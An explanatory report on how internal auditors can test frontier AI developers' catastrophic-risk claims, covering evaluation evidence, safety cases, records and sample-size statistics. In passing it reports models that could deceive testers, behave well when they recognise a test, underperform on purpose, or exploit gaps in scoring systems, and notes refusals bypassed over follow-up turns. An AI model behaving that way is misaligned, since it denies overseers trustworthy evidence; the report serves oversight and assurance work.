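# Assessing Frontier AI Catastrophic Risk: The Evidence Available to Internal Auditors

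## Internal audit and the safety claims it examines

Internal audit examines an organisation's governance, risk management and controls from within. It reports to the board of directors, not to the executives whose work it examines. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) dates the discipline to the 1930s and describes it as standard in listed companies, financial firms and public institutions. Internal audit provides assurance, which is a statement, backed by evidence, about whether a claim holds or a control works.

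Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, publish claims about catastrophic risk. A company may claim that its new model gives no serious help to someone building a biological weapon, or concede that the model could help but claim that refusals, monitoring and access limits keep the risk low. The company's internal auditor has to tell the board whether the evidence supports the claim.

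*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) points out that the term "internal audit" causes some confusion in AI. Researchers often use it for any check by a company's own staff, such as a check of a single model. In corporate governance, it means a specific team with a defined purpose and place in the company, led by a chief audit executive, so a company whose staff often check its models may still have no internal audit function.

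Model evaluators give a model tasks and record what it can do, while internal auditors examine whether the results justify the company's conclusion. Auditors check whether the team ran the tests that mattered, whether it ran them on the model it later released, and who decided what the scores meant. They may rerun a test or hire specialists to attack a safeguard, but they mainly study how the company reached its conclusion.

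### Three lines and a board

The Three Lines Model is the usual way to describe these roles. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's global association, reissued it on 8 July 2026 as one of its *Statements of Position*. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) reports that the core structure has not changed. Management is the first line, which owns the risks and runs the controls from day to day. Specialists in risk, compliance or security form the second line, which advises, monitors and challenges managers. Internal audit is the third line, which gives independent assurance and advice and makes no management decisions.

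At a frontier developer, the first line would include the researchers who train a model and the managers who decide to release it. A safety team sits partly in the first line and partly in the second if it both writes the company's safety policy and runs the dangerous-capability evaluations (tests of whether a model can do, or help with, something catastrophic). However the company classifies it, that team cannot give the board independent assurance about its own evaluations.

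Boards need such assurance because non-executive directors work part-time and depend on what executives tell them. Schuett treats this as a principal-agent problem, in which the board is legally responsible for overseeing risk but the executives hold the information. Two reporting lines ease the problem. A chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the chief audit executive tells it how far to trust that account, for instance by reporting that the method behind a risk estimate is flawed.

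The IIA calls for safeguards to protect internal audit's independence when a chief audit executive takes on second-line duties. Auditors who come from a safety team pose a similar problem, and Gomez and colleagues see a need for a cooling-off period before anyone audits controls they helped design. Auditors can still share information with the risk team. The IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026), a bulletin for directors, presents independence as compatible with close coordination.

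External auditors work for a separate organisation. The most familiar example is an accounting firm that checks a company's financial statements against a recognised accounting standard. External auditors are more independent of management than any employee can be, and Gomez and colleagues cite surveys in which stakeholders trust external assurance more. An internal team has longer experience of how the company works and can see sensitive material without taking it outside the company's security systems. The two kinds of auditor are supposed to use each other's work. Standard 9.5 of the IIA's rules requires the chief audit executive to coordinate with other providers of assurance and consider relying on them, so an outside evaluator's report becomes evidence for the internal auditor to weigh.

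### From catastrophic harm to capability threshold

Developers and researchers commonly sort catastrophic AI risk into three technical domains, which Gomez and colleagues take from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The first is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with the biological and chemical parts getting most of the attention here. The second is cyberattack, where a model finds or exploits weaknesses in computer systems at a scale or level of skill that attackers could not otherwise reach. The third is autonomous behaviour, which could lead to loss of control. Schuett describes the worry that agents might copy themselves, acquire resources and seek power.

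Harm of this kind can occur before a model is publicly released. A thief could copy the model's weights (the numbers produced by training that make up the model), an employee could misuse an unreleased system, or the system could act harmfully inside the company. Weak access controls and poor oversight make each of these more likely, and testing the model alone will not reveal those weaknesses.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy for deciding when a model has become dangerous enough to need stronger protection. The best-known examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The developer starts from a harm and works out how a person, or the model itself, could cause it. It then sets a capability threshold, which is the level of ability at which a model would make that path to harm materially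 easier. For each threshold, the developer names the protections it will have in place, and it tests new models to learn whether they have reached the threshold.

An auditor can therefore face two different claims. A developer may argue that its model is below the threshold, a claim that depends almost entirely on whether the tests would have detected the dangerous ability if the model had it. Or the developer may accept that the model has crossed the threshold, or might have, and argue that its safeguards are sufficient. Gomez and colleagues note that recent releases had crossed thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and triggered stronger protections, and that arguments that a model lacks a dangerous ability had directed most attention to model tests. Once a model has crossed a threshold, the auditor also has to examine classifiers (programs that screen requests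 or answers for harmful content), the monitoring of users, the security of the weights and the people who approve a release.

Frameworks also change, so an auditor has to test a release against the version in force on the day of the decision. In a text he updated in 2024, Schuett read all three of the policies above as commitments to pause if safeguards fell short. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, February 2026). Schuett's underlying worry still applies after this change. When a finding of "inadequate" would delay the company by months, the people who make the finding have a strong incentive to reach a different one.

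### Evidence, and how much assurance it supports

The internal audit profession's rules are set out in the IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), which took effect on 9 January 2025, according to a guide of the same name by the accounting firm Grant Thornton. Under these rules, assurance always involves comparing the criteria (how things should be) with the condition (how they are), and a gap between the two is a finding. A safety framework can supply the criteria if its wording is specific enough. If a developer has promised "adequate" safeguards without giving a measure of adequacy, the auditor has little to compare the facts with and should tell the board this first.

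Standard 14.1 sets three tests for the information behind an audit. It must be relevant, reliable and sufficient.

Relevant information fits the objectives and scope of the audit and contributes to its result. Suppose the claim is that a model gives novices little practical help in growing a pathogen. The model's score on a multiple-choice biology exam is only weakly relevant to that claim, because the exam measures the model's knowledge rather than what people could do with the model's help.

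Reliable information is factual and current. The IIA considers it stronger when the auditor obtained it directly or from an independent source, when other information corroborates it, or when it comes from a system with effective controls. By these criteria, a score on a product manager's slide is weak evidence, but it becomes much stronger if the auditor also finds it in the evaluation logs and an outside evaluator independently gets a similar figure. Keeping information current is unusually hard in AI, where a new model or a new way of prompting an old one can make a result outdated within months.

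Information is sufficient if a prudent, informed and competent person could use it to repeat the auditor's work and reach the same conclusions. Even a two-hundred-page report is insufficient if it gives an average score but omits the prompts, the number of attempts and the tools the model had. Language models often answer the same question differently, so a rerun doesn't have to produce identical outputs, but it must lead to the same conclusion.

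When evidence is insufficient, the auditor must decide whether to gather more. If relevant evidence cannot be obtained, the auditor must decide whether to report that as a finding. This requirement may apply often at a company that closely guards its technical secrets.

Auditors express their confidence in a conclusion as one of two levels of assurance. Reasonable assurance means high but not absolute confidence. Limited assurance means lower confidence, based on less evidence. The IIA ties the choice to the nature, timing and extent of the work and sets no percentage for either level. For a classifier meant to block questions about nerve agents, an auditor who has read the design documents and found them sensible can offer limited assurance, and only about the design. An auditor who has also watched specialists attack the classifier and checked logs from several months of real use might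 reach reasonable assurance that it works as intended, but could not guarantee that it will block every attack.

### Schuett's case for the function

Schuett starts from five difficulties in governing frontier AI. Dangerous abilities can appear without warning. Developers struggle to stop a released model from causing harm. Models spread through copying, theft or open release. There is little historical data for estimating their risks. Finally, as far as the public record showed, developers had not adopted ordinary risk governance measures, such as a board risk committee or a chief risk officer. Internal audit does not directly address the first three difficulties. It helps with the last two, where the problems are poor risk assessment and the lack of anyone responsible for noticing it.

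His most concrete argument concerns evaluations, which he thinks can mislead in four ways, and for each he gives the auditor something to do:

- A developer may never test for a given ability. The auditor can examine how the company chose its tests and ask what other developers run.
- Results from a laboratory may not carry over to the real world. The auditor can try to predict later results from earlier ones, which shows decision-makers how far to trust them.
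- The people who build the model often evaluate it as well, and may play down a worrying result. The auditor can sit in on the discussion and challenge the reading.
- Most tests record behaviour and leave its causes unexplained, so a model able to deceive its testers could pass. Auditors with the technical skill could test for deception.

The auditor could also hire outside specialists to test the company's security. To learn whether the company follows the substance of its safety framework or only meets its formal requirements, the auditor could attend meetings, interview staff and read documents.

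Schuett's second argument is about the board. In 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and several of them then had to resign. The directors reportedly felt that Altman had withheld information from them. Schuett does not claim that an internal audit function would have changed the outcome, and he warns that many details were not public. Still, the episode shows how much can depend on what directors know, and developers have since given their boards a larger role in decisions about dangerous models.

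He adds a third use, less typical of the profession. An engineer who believes a model shows early signs of seeking power, and whose manager wants to release it anyway, could take the concern to the auditors. The engineer has more reason to trust them because they are not part of management, and can give them sensitive details without sending those details outside the company.

Research from other industries associates internal audit with stronger controls, better fraud prevention and better financial performance. This does not show that internal audit causes these benefits, since well-run companies may be more likely to build good audit teams. Schuett found no frontier developer with an internal audit function, so none of the studies concerns one. The case for internal audit at frontier developers therefore rests on analogy and a plausible mechanism. Schuett acknowledges that audit slows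 work down, that management can capture it and that few people know both auditing and AI.

### Four design choices

Gomez and colleagues examine how a developer would set up an internal audit function, which Schuett left open. They treat scope, sourcing, frequency and access as separate decisions, although each one narrows the options for the others.

Auditors set the scope first because no team can audit everything. The recommended approach is risk-based planning, in which auditors take a harm, trace the ways it could happen, and mark the points where a control should stop it. Each of those points is a candidate for an audit. The worked example is an outsider who uses a model for a catastrophic cyberattack.

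| What the auditor examines | Level | What the board learns |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability evaluation for cyber | Model | Whether the tests find offensive ability before release |
| Safety classifier | Model | Whether it blocks harmful output when people try to defeat it |
| Monitoring after release | System | Whether the company would notice misuse |
| Incident response | System | Whether the company could contain misuse once confirmed |
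| Release decisions | Governance | Whether the people deciding gave cyber risk its due weight |

In the sample plan that follows, the cyber evaluation gets 100 auditor-days in the first quarter and incident response gets 80 in the third. The figures are illustrative, but at this scale auditing one evaluation programme could occupy a small team for weeks.

The three levels of audit differ in cost and in how long their findings stay valid. Audits of the model examine the source of danger most directly, but they need scarce specialists, can delay a release, and become outdated fastest as people find new ways around safeguards. Audits of the surrounding systems draw on established computer security practice and their findings last longer, though they cannot show how dangerous the model is. Governance audits cost the least and their findings last longest, but they can miss serious risks entirely.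 Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had documented risk registers and incident policies, yet it had left known vulnerabilities unpatched.

A developer can employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm for all audits, or keep a chief audit executive and bring in specialists for particular audits. Employees know the company and keep its secrets inside, but outsiders may doubt their independence. An outside firm looks more independent and can start quickly, but the developer must either share sensitive material with it or have it audit without that material. Gomez and colleagues prefer the mixed arrangement, though they acknowledge that it takes careful coordination. Their preference is a reasoned judgement, since no frontier developer has published a trial of any of the three. A company can also change its arrangement over time, as the British bank Monzo did when it moved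 from a fully outsourced function to a mostly in-house one between 2018 and 2024.

They take an annual audit of high-risk areas as the professional baseline and think it suits governance and stable systems. Faster-moving areas may need half-yearly or quarterly audits, especially after an incident or an unexpected jump in capability. A rapid review can report within six to eight weeks but gives only limited assurance. Automated checks can run continuously where a system produces suitable data, but someone must audit the checks. Every extra audit also takes time from the safety staff who must answer the auditors' questions.

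An auditor's conclusions depend most on access. The profession expects auditors to see everything they need. At a frontier developer, that might include model weights whose theft could be catastrophic, so companies have a legitimate reason to limit access, though doing so is also convenient for them. Gomez and colleagues sort the material into structural, procedural, operational and technical information, ranging roughly from organisation charts to weights and logs. An auditor who sees only policies and procedures can judge whether a control makes sense on paper, but needs interviews and incident records to tell whether anybody follows it. Investigators found this kind of gap between written controls and practice at Boeing in the case of the 737 MAX. Without technical information, the auditor may be unable to give any assurance about the model itself.

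A company can give auditors access without handing over copies. It can have them work in a sealed room or on a computer with no outside connection, and give each of them only what the task requires. It can also cap the time and the number of queries. OpenAI did this when it let Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, inspect the private reasoning of two of its models, o3 and o4-mini. If these measures are not enough, Gomez and colleagues hold that the auditor should give only limited assurance and explain how the missing evidence affects the conclusion.

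### Who has such a function, and who now asks for assurance

Frontier AI developers disclose very little about whether internal audit examines their safety claims. Schuett, working from public information, found no sign of an internal audit function at any of them, but noted that some might have one under another name. Gomez and colleagues, writing in December 2025, name none either. They found little evidence that assurance at these companies went beyond security certificates and tests of particular models to cover governance as a whole or compliance with safety frameworks. Anthropic has an internal team with a mandate to show how its safety methods could fail, and that team reviewed the company's pilot report on sabotage risk. Such scrutiny is useful, but neither paper describes the team as a third line that answers to the board. Internal audit is standard at large listed companies, a group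 that includes Alphabet and Meta, but neither paper reports any disclosure about whether those two companies' auditors examine catastrophic AI risk.

Only one of the outside demands for assurance, Commitment 8 of the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, is mainly about arrangements inside the company. The Code applies to developers that have signed it, and Commitment 8 covers responsibility for "systemic risk", the EU's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. According to Gomez and colleagues, a signatory must define, allocate and document responsibility for assessing whether its risk processes are adequate, and the results must reach the board or an equivalent body. The company can choose who does this work. An internal audit function would be a natural way to comply, but Gomez and colleagues do not read the commitment as requiring one.

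Illinois SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028, so no developer has yet gone through one. A report by the company's own staff would not replace the independent auditor's. California's AB 1405 provides for a registry of auditors, which governs who may offer audits but does not by itself require developers to buy one. Before citing either measure as a binding duty, an internal auditor should have counsel confirm its legal status, final text and starting date.

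The newest demand is a political one, made on 29 September 2026, when President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed a White House Accord on what it terms super intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, September 2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It therefore concerns both internal and external assurance, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. An internal auditor at a signatory can use it mainly as a criterion, because the company has now publicly promised to have certain controls and the board can ask whether it has them.

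## Tracing a safety claim to the records behind it

An auditor cannot test the sentence "this model has not crossed the threshold" as it stands, because it packs several decisions into a few words. Someone wrote the threshold, and someone may since have revised it. A team picked a version of the model, chose tests and read the results, and a person or committee with authority then settled the matter. Written out, the claim becomes a list of questions that documents can answer:

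- Which version of the safety framework applied on the day of the decision, and what does its wording require?
- Does "this model" mean the released one, an earlier snapshot from training, or a variant without refusals?
- Which tests did the team run, and what result would have counted as crossing?
- What results did it get, including any that it left out of the published report?
- Who decided, when, and who disagreed?

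A claim that a model "has not crossed" a threshold can mean that the team found evidence that the model falls short of it, or only that the team found no proof that the model crosses it, so an auditor needs to check which is meant. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes a borderline case. (A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests and safeguards.) A variant of Mythos 5.1 without refusals scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test's targets were simulated people and because the test appeared saturated, meaning that models score too high for it to rule anything out. Someone summarizing this result for the board can easily change "inconclusive" to "not crossed", and an auditor will only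 notice by going back to the original result.

### Cannot, prevented, or not inclined

A developer can argue that a model is safe on three grounds, each of which needs its own evidence: the model cannot do the harmful thing, safeguards stop it, or the model does not tend to do it.

To show that a model cannot help design a pathogen, evaluators have to try hard to make it help, a process they call elicitation. They use a variant that does not refuse, because refusals would hide what the model knows, and they give it good prompts, suitable tools and enough attempts. The claim is refuted if the model gives convincing help even once. If it never does, the strength of the support for the claim depends on how good the elicitation was.

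A company that relies on safeguards accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that its model could help cause catastrophic harm. Evaluators therefore have to attack the product that customers use, with its classifiers and monitoring switched on. They should judge whole conversations, because a model may refuse a request and then answer it after a few follow-up questions. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* covers work in which Anthropic's researchers describe this weakness.

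A model's inclinations matter most where the model itself would cause the harm. Evidence about them comes from simulated scenarios, from monitoring the model's work inside the company and from reviews of its training. All of this evidence is open to the objection that a model might behave well because it recognises a test. Claims about weapons rarely rest on inclination alone, since the intention to cause harm comes from a determined user.

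Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights but different safeguards. A claim that the model cannot do something therefore has to hold for both, but Anthropic has to show separately for each product that the safeguards work. Confusing evidence about a model with evidence about its safeguards can also make the model look worse than it is. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, reports that in tests of the model as an agent, it refused a smaller share of malicious requests than any other model compared. Anthropic ran those tests without the additional safeguards it uses in production, so the result reflects the model's own readiness to refuse and does not show how well the finished product blocks misuse.

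### Safety cases

A safety case sets out how such claims fit together. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and trace them to older safety-critical industries. A main claim sits at the top, narrower claims support it, and every branch should end in evidence. An auditor can follow each branch to see whether it does, and if it ends in a bare assertion, a record is missing.

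The misalignment section of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) follows this structure. Misalignment is the danger that a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. Eight numbered claims support the overall assessment, and they draw on all three grounds. Claim 1 concerns ability and states that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Claims 2 to 4 concern inclination, for example that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". Claims 5 and 6 state that Anthropic's protections are likely, or in the worst case somewhat likely, to mitigate the harm if a model is misaligned.

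Claim 3 rests on four lines of argument: Anthropic's experience with earlier models, its experience with deliberately adversarial training, the particular training the new models received, and its alignment assessment. Each one supports "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", yet together they are meant to support "very unlikely". That step is sound if the four are reasonably independent, but much weaker if one mistake could undermine several of them, for instance if the tests that cleared the earlier models miss the same problems as the tests of the new ones. An auditor should find out whether anyone at the company examined this overlap, but does not have to settle the probability. Claim 7, that the threat modelling is sufficient, is harder still to assess because no test can confirm it. The auditor can only look at how the team drew up its list of threats and which ones it discarded.

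A safety case holds for a stated context, so the company has to make a new argument when the context changes. A case for training a model in a sealed environment relies on that isolation. Once staff use the model on live systems, or customers get access to it, the company needs other evidence. An auditor can compare the date of each case with the dates of the development stage it was supposed to cover.

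### The records in order

The records behind a safety claim fall under the four types of information that Gomez and colleagues distinguish. The safety framework and board minutes are structural, and evaluation methods and system documentation are procedural. Interviews, walkthroughs and incident records are operational, and weights, logs and raw results are technical.

Gomez and colleagues also propose control tests, which are specific checks on whether a control did its job. The ones most useful for tracing a claim are these:

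| Record | Type | Control test |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Structural | Find documented cases where it halted or changed a decision |
| Model weights | Technical | Confirm cryptographically that the company released the version it evaluated |
| Change logs | Technical | Look for unauthorised or undocumented changes to code and settings |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Technical | Confirm that elicitation was rigorous and the results reflect the model's abilities |
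| Unredacted red-team reports | Operational | Judge the severity of successful attacks and whether the fixes reach root causes |
| Security and usage logs | Technical | Investigate attacks that the company detected and blocked |
| Incident reports | Operational | Verify that incidents led to changes in models, controls or policy |
| Risk appetite statement | Structural | Compare release decisions with the stated numerical limits |
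| Board and committee minutes | Structural | Look for releases that went ahead despite recorded, unresolved concerns |

An auditor starts with the framework text because it determines what the other records have to show. Sometimes its scope alone undermines a claim. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to covered models that have been released. It applies to internal use only in some cases, and then only to risks from circumventing oversight. A statement that an unreleased model complies with the framework may therefore not cover biological risk at all.

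Auditors will find it harder to establish whether a framework affects decisions. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, while it strengthened safeguards. The pause looks like the documented case that the control test requires. But OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules at the same time, so an auditor would need internal records to learn whether the framework required the pause or executives chose it for other reasons.

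The evaluation plan should state in advance which result would count as crossing the threshold. Its date matters as much as its content, because a team that sets the pass mark after seeing the scores can choose one that suits it. Even without results, a plan can support some assurance. Gomez and colleagues describe how METR, an independent research organisation that evaluates frontier models, reviewed OpenAI's method for checking whether someone could retrain its gpt-oss-120b model to a dangerous level of ability. METR based its recommendations only on documentation, without access to the weights or direct testing, so its review could support a conclusion about the method but not about the model.

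The auditor then has to confirm that the company tested the model it released. Anthropic states that, unless it specifies otherwise, the evaluations in its 5.1 system card come from the final snapshots. An insider can check this by comparing hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and changing a single weight changes it. If the hash in the evaluation log matches the one on the production servers, the weights are the same. The classifiers, standing instructions and tools around the model can still differ, so the auditor has to compare those too. In inability tests, the hashes may differ by design, because a variant without refusals can have different weights. In that case the change logs have to show how the two versions are related.

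Raw transcripts let the auditor see why a model failed. A score of zero supports a claim of inability only if the model failed because it lacked the ability, rather than because it refused, a tool crashed or time ran out. Automated grading also introduces errors. Kumari, citing Anthropic's research, reports that a warning in a response can lead an AI judge to pass it despite dangerous details elsewhere. The auditor can grade a sample by hand and recalculate the published figure from the raw scores.

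Red teams attack the model on purpose, and auditors need to read their reports in full. A company may have blocked the exact prompt that worked without fixing the underlying weakness. A specialist can check this with little effort by rewording the attack and trying it again.

To assess safeguard results, the auditor first needs a list of every route to the model, because a classifier protects only the traffic that passes through it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes traffic that did not pass through the filters, and testing the public product would not have revealed it. The company may also have deleted relevant logs. Gomez and colleagues give an invented audit finding in which a company deleted conversation data under its normal retention rules before it could investigate an incident. It is sensible to ask about retention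 periods at the start of an audit and have the relevant logs kept.

The auditor can learn what the decision-makers knew from the committee's minutes and the signed decision. An approval dated before the final results arrived is a finding in itself. Minutes seldom record every objection, so the auditor should also interview the people who ran the tests and ask what they told the committee.

The chain ends with the publication, and the auditor can follow the chain in both directions. The auditor can trace published sentences back to find claims that have no support, and can also trace forward from the raw results to find any that the company left out, which a backward trace would miss.

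### What outsiders can see

Anthropic publishes a system card with each model and expects to publish a risk report every three to six months. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that the cards focus on assessing what its models can do, while the risk reports go beyond the properties of the models. A card can therefore rely on a risk report older than the model it describes. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic cites its August report for the judgement that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low. An auditor would ask who checked that the August argument still held for a model released in late September.

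*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) finds that developers also show little consistency in the details they disclose about each test. As a remedy, it offers a Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports (STREAM). The first version covers chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that yield a score. The standard addresses the quality of the reporting, not the quality of the evaluation or the conclusion drawn from it, so a developer could meet it in full while reporting a poor test.

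A follow-up study, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), used STREAM as a checklist for three reports from spring 2025 to identify changes that would noticeably help readers and recommendations that developers might find hard to follow. All three reports predate the standard, so gaps in them reflect the habits of the time more than any refusal to comply. The study is also too small and too old to be used to grade cards from late 2026. An internal auditor can repeat the exercise on a draft card, while the team can still add what is missing.

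Some records never reach the public. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines part of Anthropic's February risk report, lists what Anthropic shared with METR privately: an internal review of the report, some results of monitoring for faster AI research, the questions in a staff survey with details of the follow-up, and a version of the report containing five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public one. An internal auditor with proper access could also examine the individual survey answers and the monitoring data.

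### The CB-2 finding for Claude Opus 5.5

In its system card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities, which relate to making known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2 capabilities, which relate to novel ones. According to the executive summary, Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 in Anthropic's tests. It did not improve on several of the weaknesses that had disqualified Mythos 5.1, and those weaknesses limit its ability to substitute for scarce human expertise. This is an inability claim that rests largely on a comparison with another model.

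An auditor might start with the word "substitute". Anthropic changed the wording of this threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a change listed in its August risk report. According to The Next Web, the threshold used to cover AI that can "significantly help" threat actors and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In the August report, Anthropic also concedes that its models may give relevant threat actors significant uplift, meaning that people do much better with a model's help than without it. A model could therefore meet the old threshold but not the new one. There may be good reasons for the change, but the board should know that the finding of "not crossed" may depend on it. The auditor should find out who proposed the new wording, who approved it and which test results they had already seen.

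The phrase "several of the weaknesses" also needs to be spelled out, because Opus 5.5 may have improved on others. Any doubt about Mythos 5.1 also applies to the finding, and Anthropic held its judgement of that model "with some uncertainty". MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, concludes that most of that determination depends on how models failed in red-teaming by experts and non-experts. The models fell short in strategic judgement, in producing expert-level ideas and in giving well-calibrated technical guidance. The decisive records are therefore people's notes and gradings. STREAM's first version was written for benchmarks, so a card could meet it in full and still not describe most of this evidence.

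The table lists the records an auditor would need in order to repeat the reasoning. "Summary" means Anthropic has published a conclusion or an overview, and "internal" means a developer would ordinarily keep the record to itself.

| Record | Type | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Scaling Policy in force on the decision date | Structural | Public |
| Reasons for the new CB-2 wording, and its approval | Structural | Summary |
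| Threat model stating which expertise is scarce | Procedural | Summary |
| Dated plan stating which results would count as crossing | Procedural | Internal |
| Hashes of each snapshot tested and of the released model | Technical | Internal |
| Full transcripts, with prompts, tools and number of attempts | Technical | Internal |
| Results for Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1, test by test | Technical | Summary |
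| Notes and gradings from human-run tests of Mythos 5.1, and of any repeated on Opus 5.5 | Operational | Internal |
| List of disqualifying weaknesses, with the evidence on each for both models | Technical | Summary |
| Checks for deliberate underperformance on these tests | Technical | Summary, for Mythos 5.1 |
| Outside testers' terms of engagement and reports | Operational | Summary, for METR |
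| Committee minutes, including dissent | Structural | Internal |
| Signed determination, with names and date | Structural | Finding public, sign-off internal |
| Earlier drafts of the system card | Procedural | Internal |

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names Frontier Design and METR among the evaluators that tested the model before release. METR (2026) looked at AI research and development, using five tasks over ten business days of access, and did not set out to verify compliance with any specific threshold. Its work therefore does not support the CB-2 finding. An auditor would need Frontier Design's terms of engagement and report before giving its work any weight.

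Records of the biological safeguards on Opus 5.5 belong in a separate file from the evidence for the inability claim, because tests of the safeguards cannot show that the model lacks the capability. The safeguards would matter a great deal if the inability claim proved wrong. Anthropic describes them as the same expanded set it applied to Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

A finding may still be correct even if an internal record behind it does not exist. Without a dated evaluation plan, for example, the auditor cannot rule out that the team chose its standard after seeing the results. The auditor should report that to the board without disputing the conclusion. The auditor should be more persistent about the comparison with Mythos 5.1, because if each model differs only modestly from the one before, a series of releases could cross the CB-2 threshold without any single step looking important. The auditor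 should ask for at least one result that measures Opus 5.5 directly against that threshold.

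## Checking whether a test result can be trusted

If an auditor learns that a model attempted a dangerous task 20 times and never succeeded, how much they can conclude depends on how many trials the team ran, how it scored them, what the tasks contained, how hard the team tried to make the model succeed, and whether the model behaved as it would have outside a test. The auditor can take these questions in that order, because the first needs only simple arithmetic and there is no settled method for answering the last.

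### What a small sample can rule out

Call the model's true success rate on tasks of this kind p. If the trials are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the less likely an unbroken run of failures becomes. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which n failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

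For 20 trials, p is 0.139, so the success rate could still be as high as about 14%, or one attempt in seven, even if all 20 fail. To rule out a rate above 1%, the auditor sets p to 0.01 and solves for n, which gives n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.07. The team therefore needs 299 trials without a success.

| Trials, all of them failures | Highest success rate still allowed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
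| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Above about 30 trials, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer. Some teams will report 17% for 20 trials because they use a two-sided interval, which leaves 2.5% rather than 5% on the upper side. Either figure is fine if the team names its method. Reporting "0% ± 0%" is an easy mistake to make, because the ordinary standard error of a success rate s over n trials, the square root of s(1 − s)/n, is zero whenever s is zero, however few trials the team ran.

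Whether 14% is low enough depends on how many times someone can try. At that rate, a user who makes ten independent attempts has a 78% chance of at least one success. Even at 1%, a hundred attempts give a 63% chance. These figures matter most when the user can tell a success from a failure, which is usually easier with a computer intrusion than with a laboratory protocol.

Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, written for research on users' wellbeing, suggests at least 100 distinct items for complex tests with several turns of conversation and at least 1,000 for simple ones. In a test for dangerous abilities, samples of those sizes with no successes would give upper bounds of 3% and 0.3% on the success rate. Some findings about dangerous abilities rest on much less. METR reviewed one in Anthropic's February risk report that rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Even if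 all 16 had agreed and were a random sample of their colleagues, up to 17% of those colleagues could still hold the opposite view. Small samples are also a problem in trials that measure how much a model helps people.

### Repeated runs and related tasks

The formula assumes independent trials, but repeated runs of the same task may not be independent. Suppose a team gives a model 20 tasks, runs each one 15 times and records 300 failures. If the team enters n = 300, the result appears to rule out a success rate above 1%. But if a task needs a skill the model lacks, the model will fail it all 15 times, and the last 14 runs add almost no information. If every run of a task ends the same way, the team effectively has 20 observations, and the upper bound is 14%. If the runs of each task are less similar, the correct bound is between 1% and 14%.

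Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the statistics. Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger set of possible questions. The uncertainty in the average score then has two sources: the draw of questions, and the model's varying answers to the same question. With n questions and K answers to each, the variance of the average is

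(Var(x) + E[σ²]/K) / n

Here x is the model's expected score on a question and σ² is the variance of its answers to that question. A larger K shrinks only the second term. In Miller's worked example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Sampling two answers per question instead of one cuts the total variance by a third, and sampling four cuts it by half. Sampling more answers can never cut it by more than two-thirds, because the remaining third shrinks only when new questions are added.

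Related questions cause the same difficulty. DROP, a reading test, asks several questions about each passage. When Miller accounted for that grouping, the standard error for an Anthropic model rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. A test with about a ninth as many unrelated questions would have roughly the same error. Hacking tasks built on one piece of software, or biology questions about one organism, can form similar groups. An auditor should ask how many distinct tasks there were and what they had in common.

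A published rate may not show how it was calculated. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, a second-hand account of a TechCrunch story, covers tests by the startup Gray Swan of how often models exploit gaps in a scoring system instead of doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so at a rate of 0.8% across 25 scenarios. One failure in 25 single runs would be 4%, so the lower figure must come from repeated runs or partial scores. However many runs there were, the rate describes the model's behaviour in only 25 situations.

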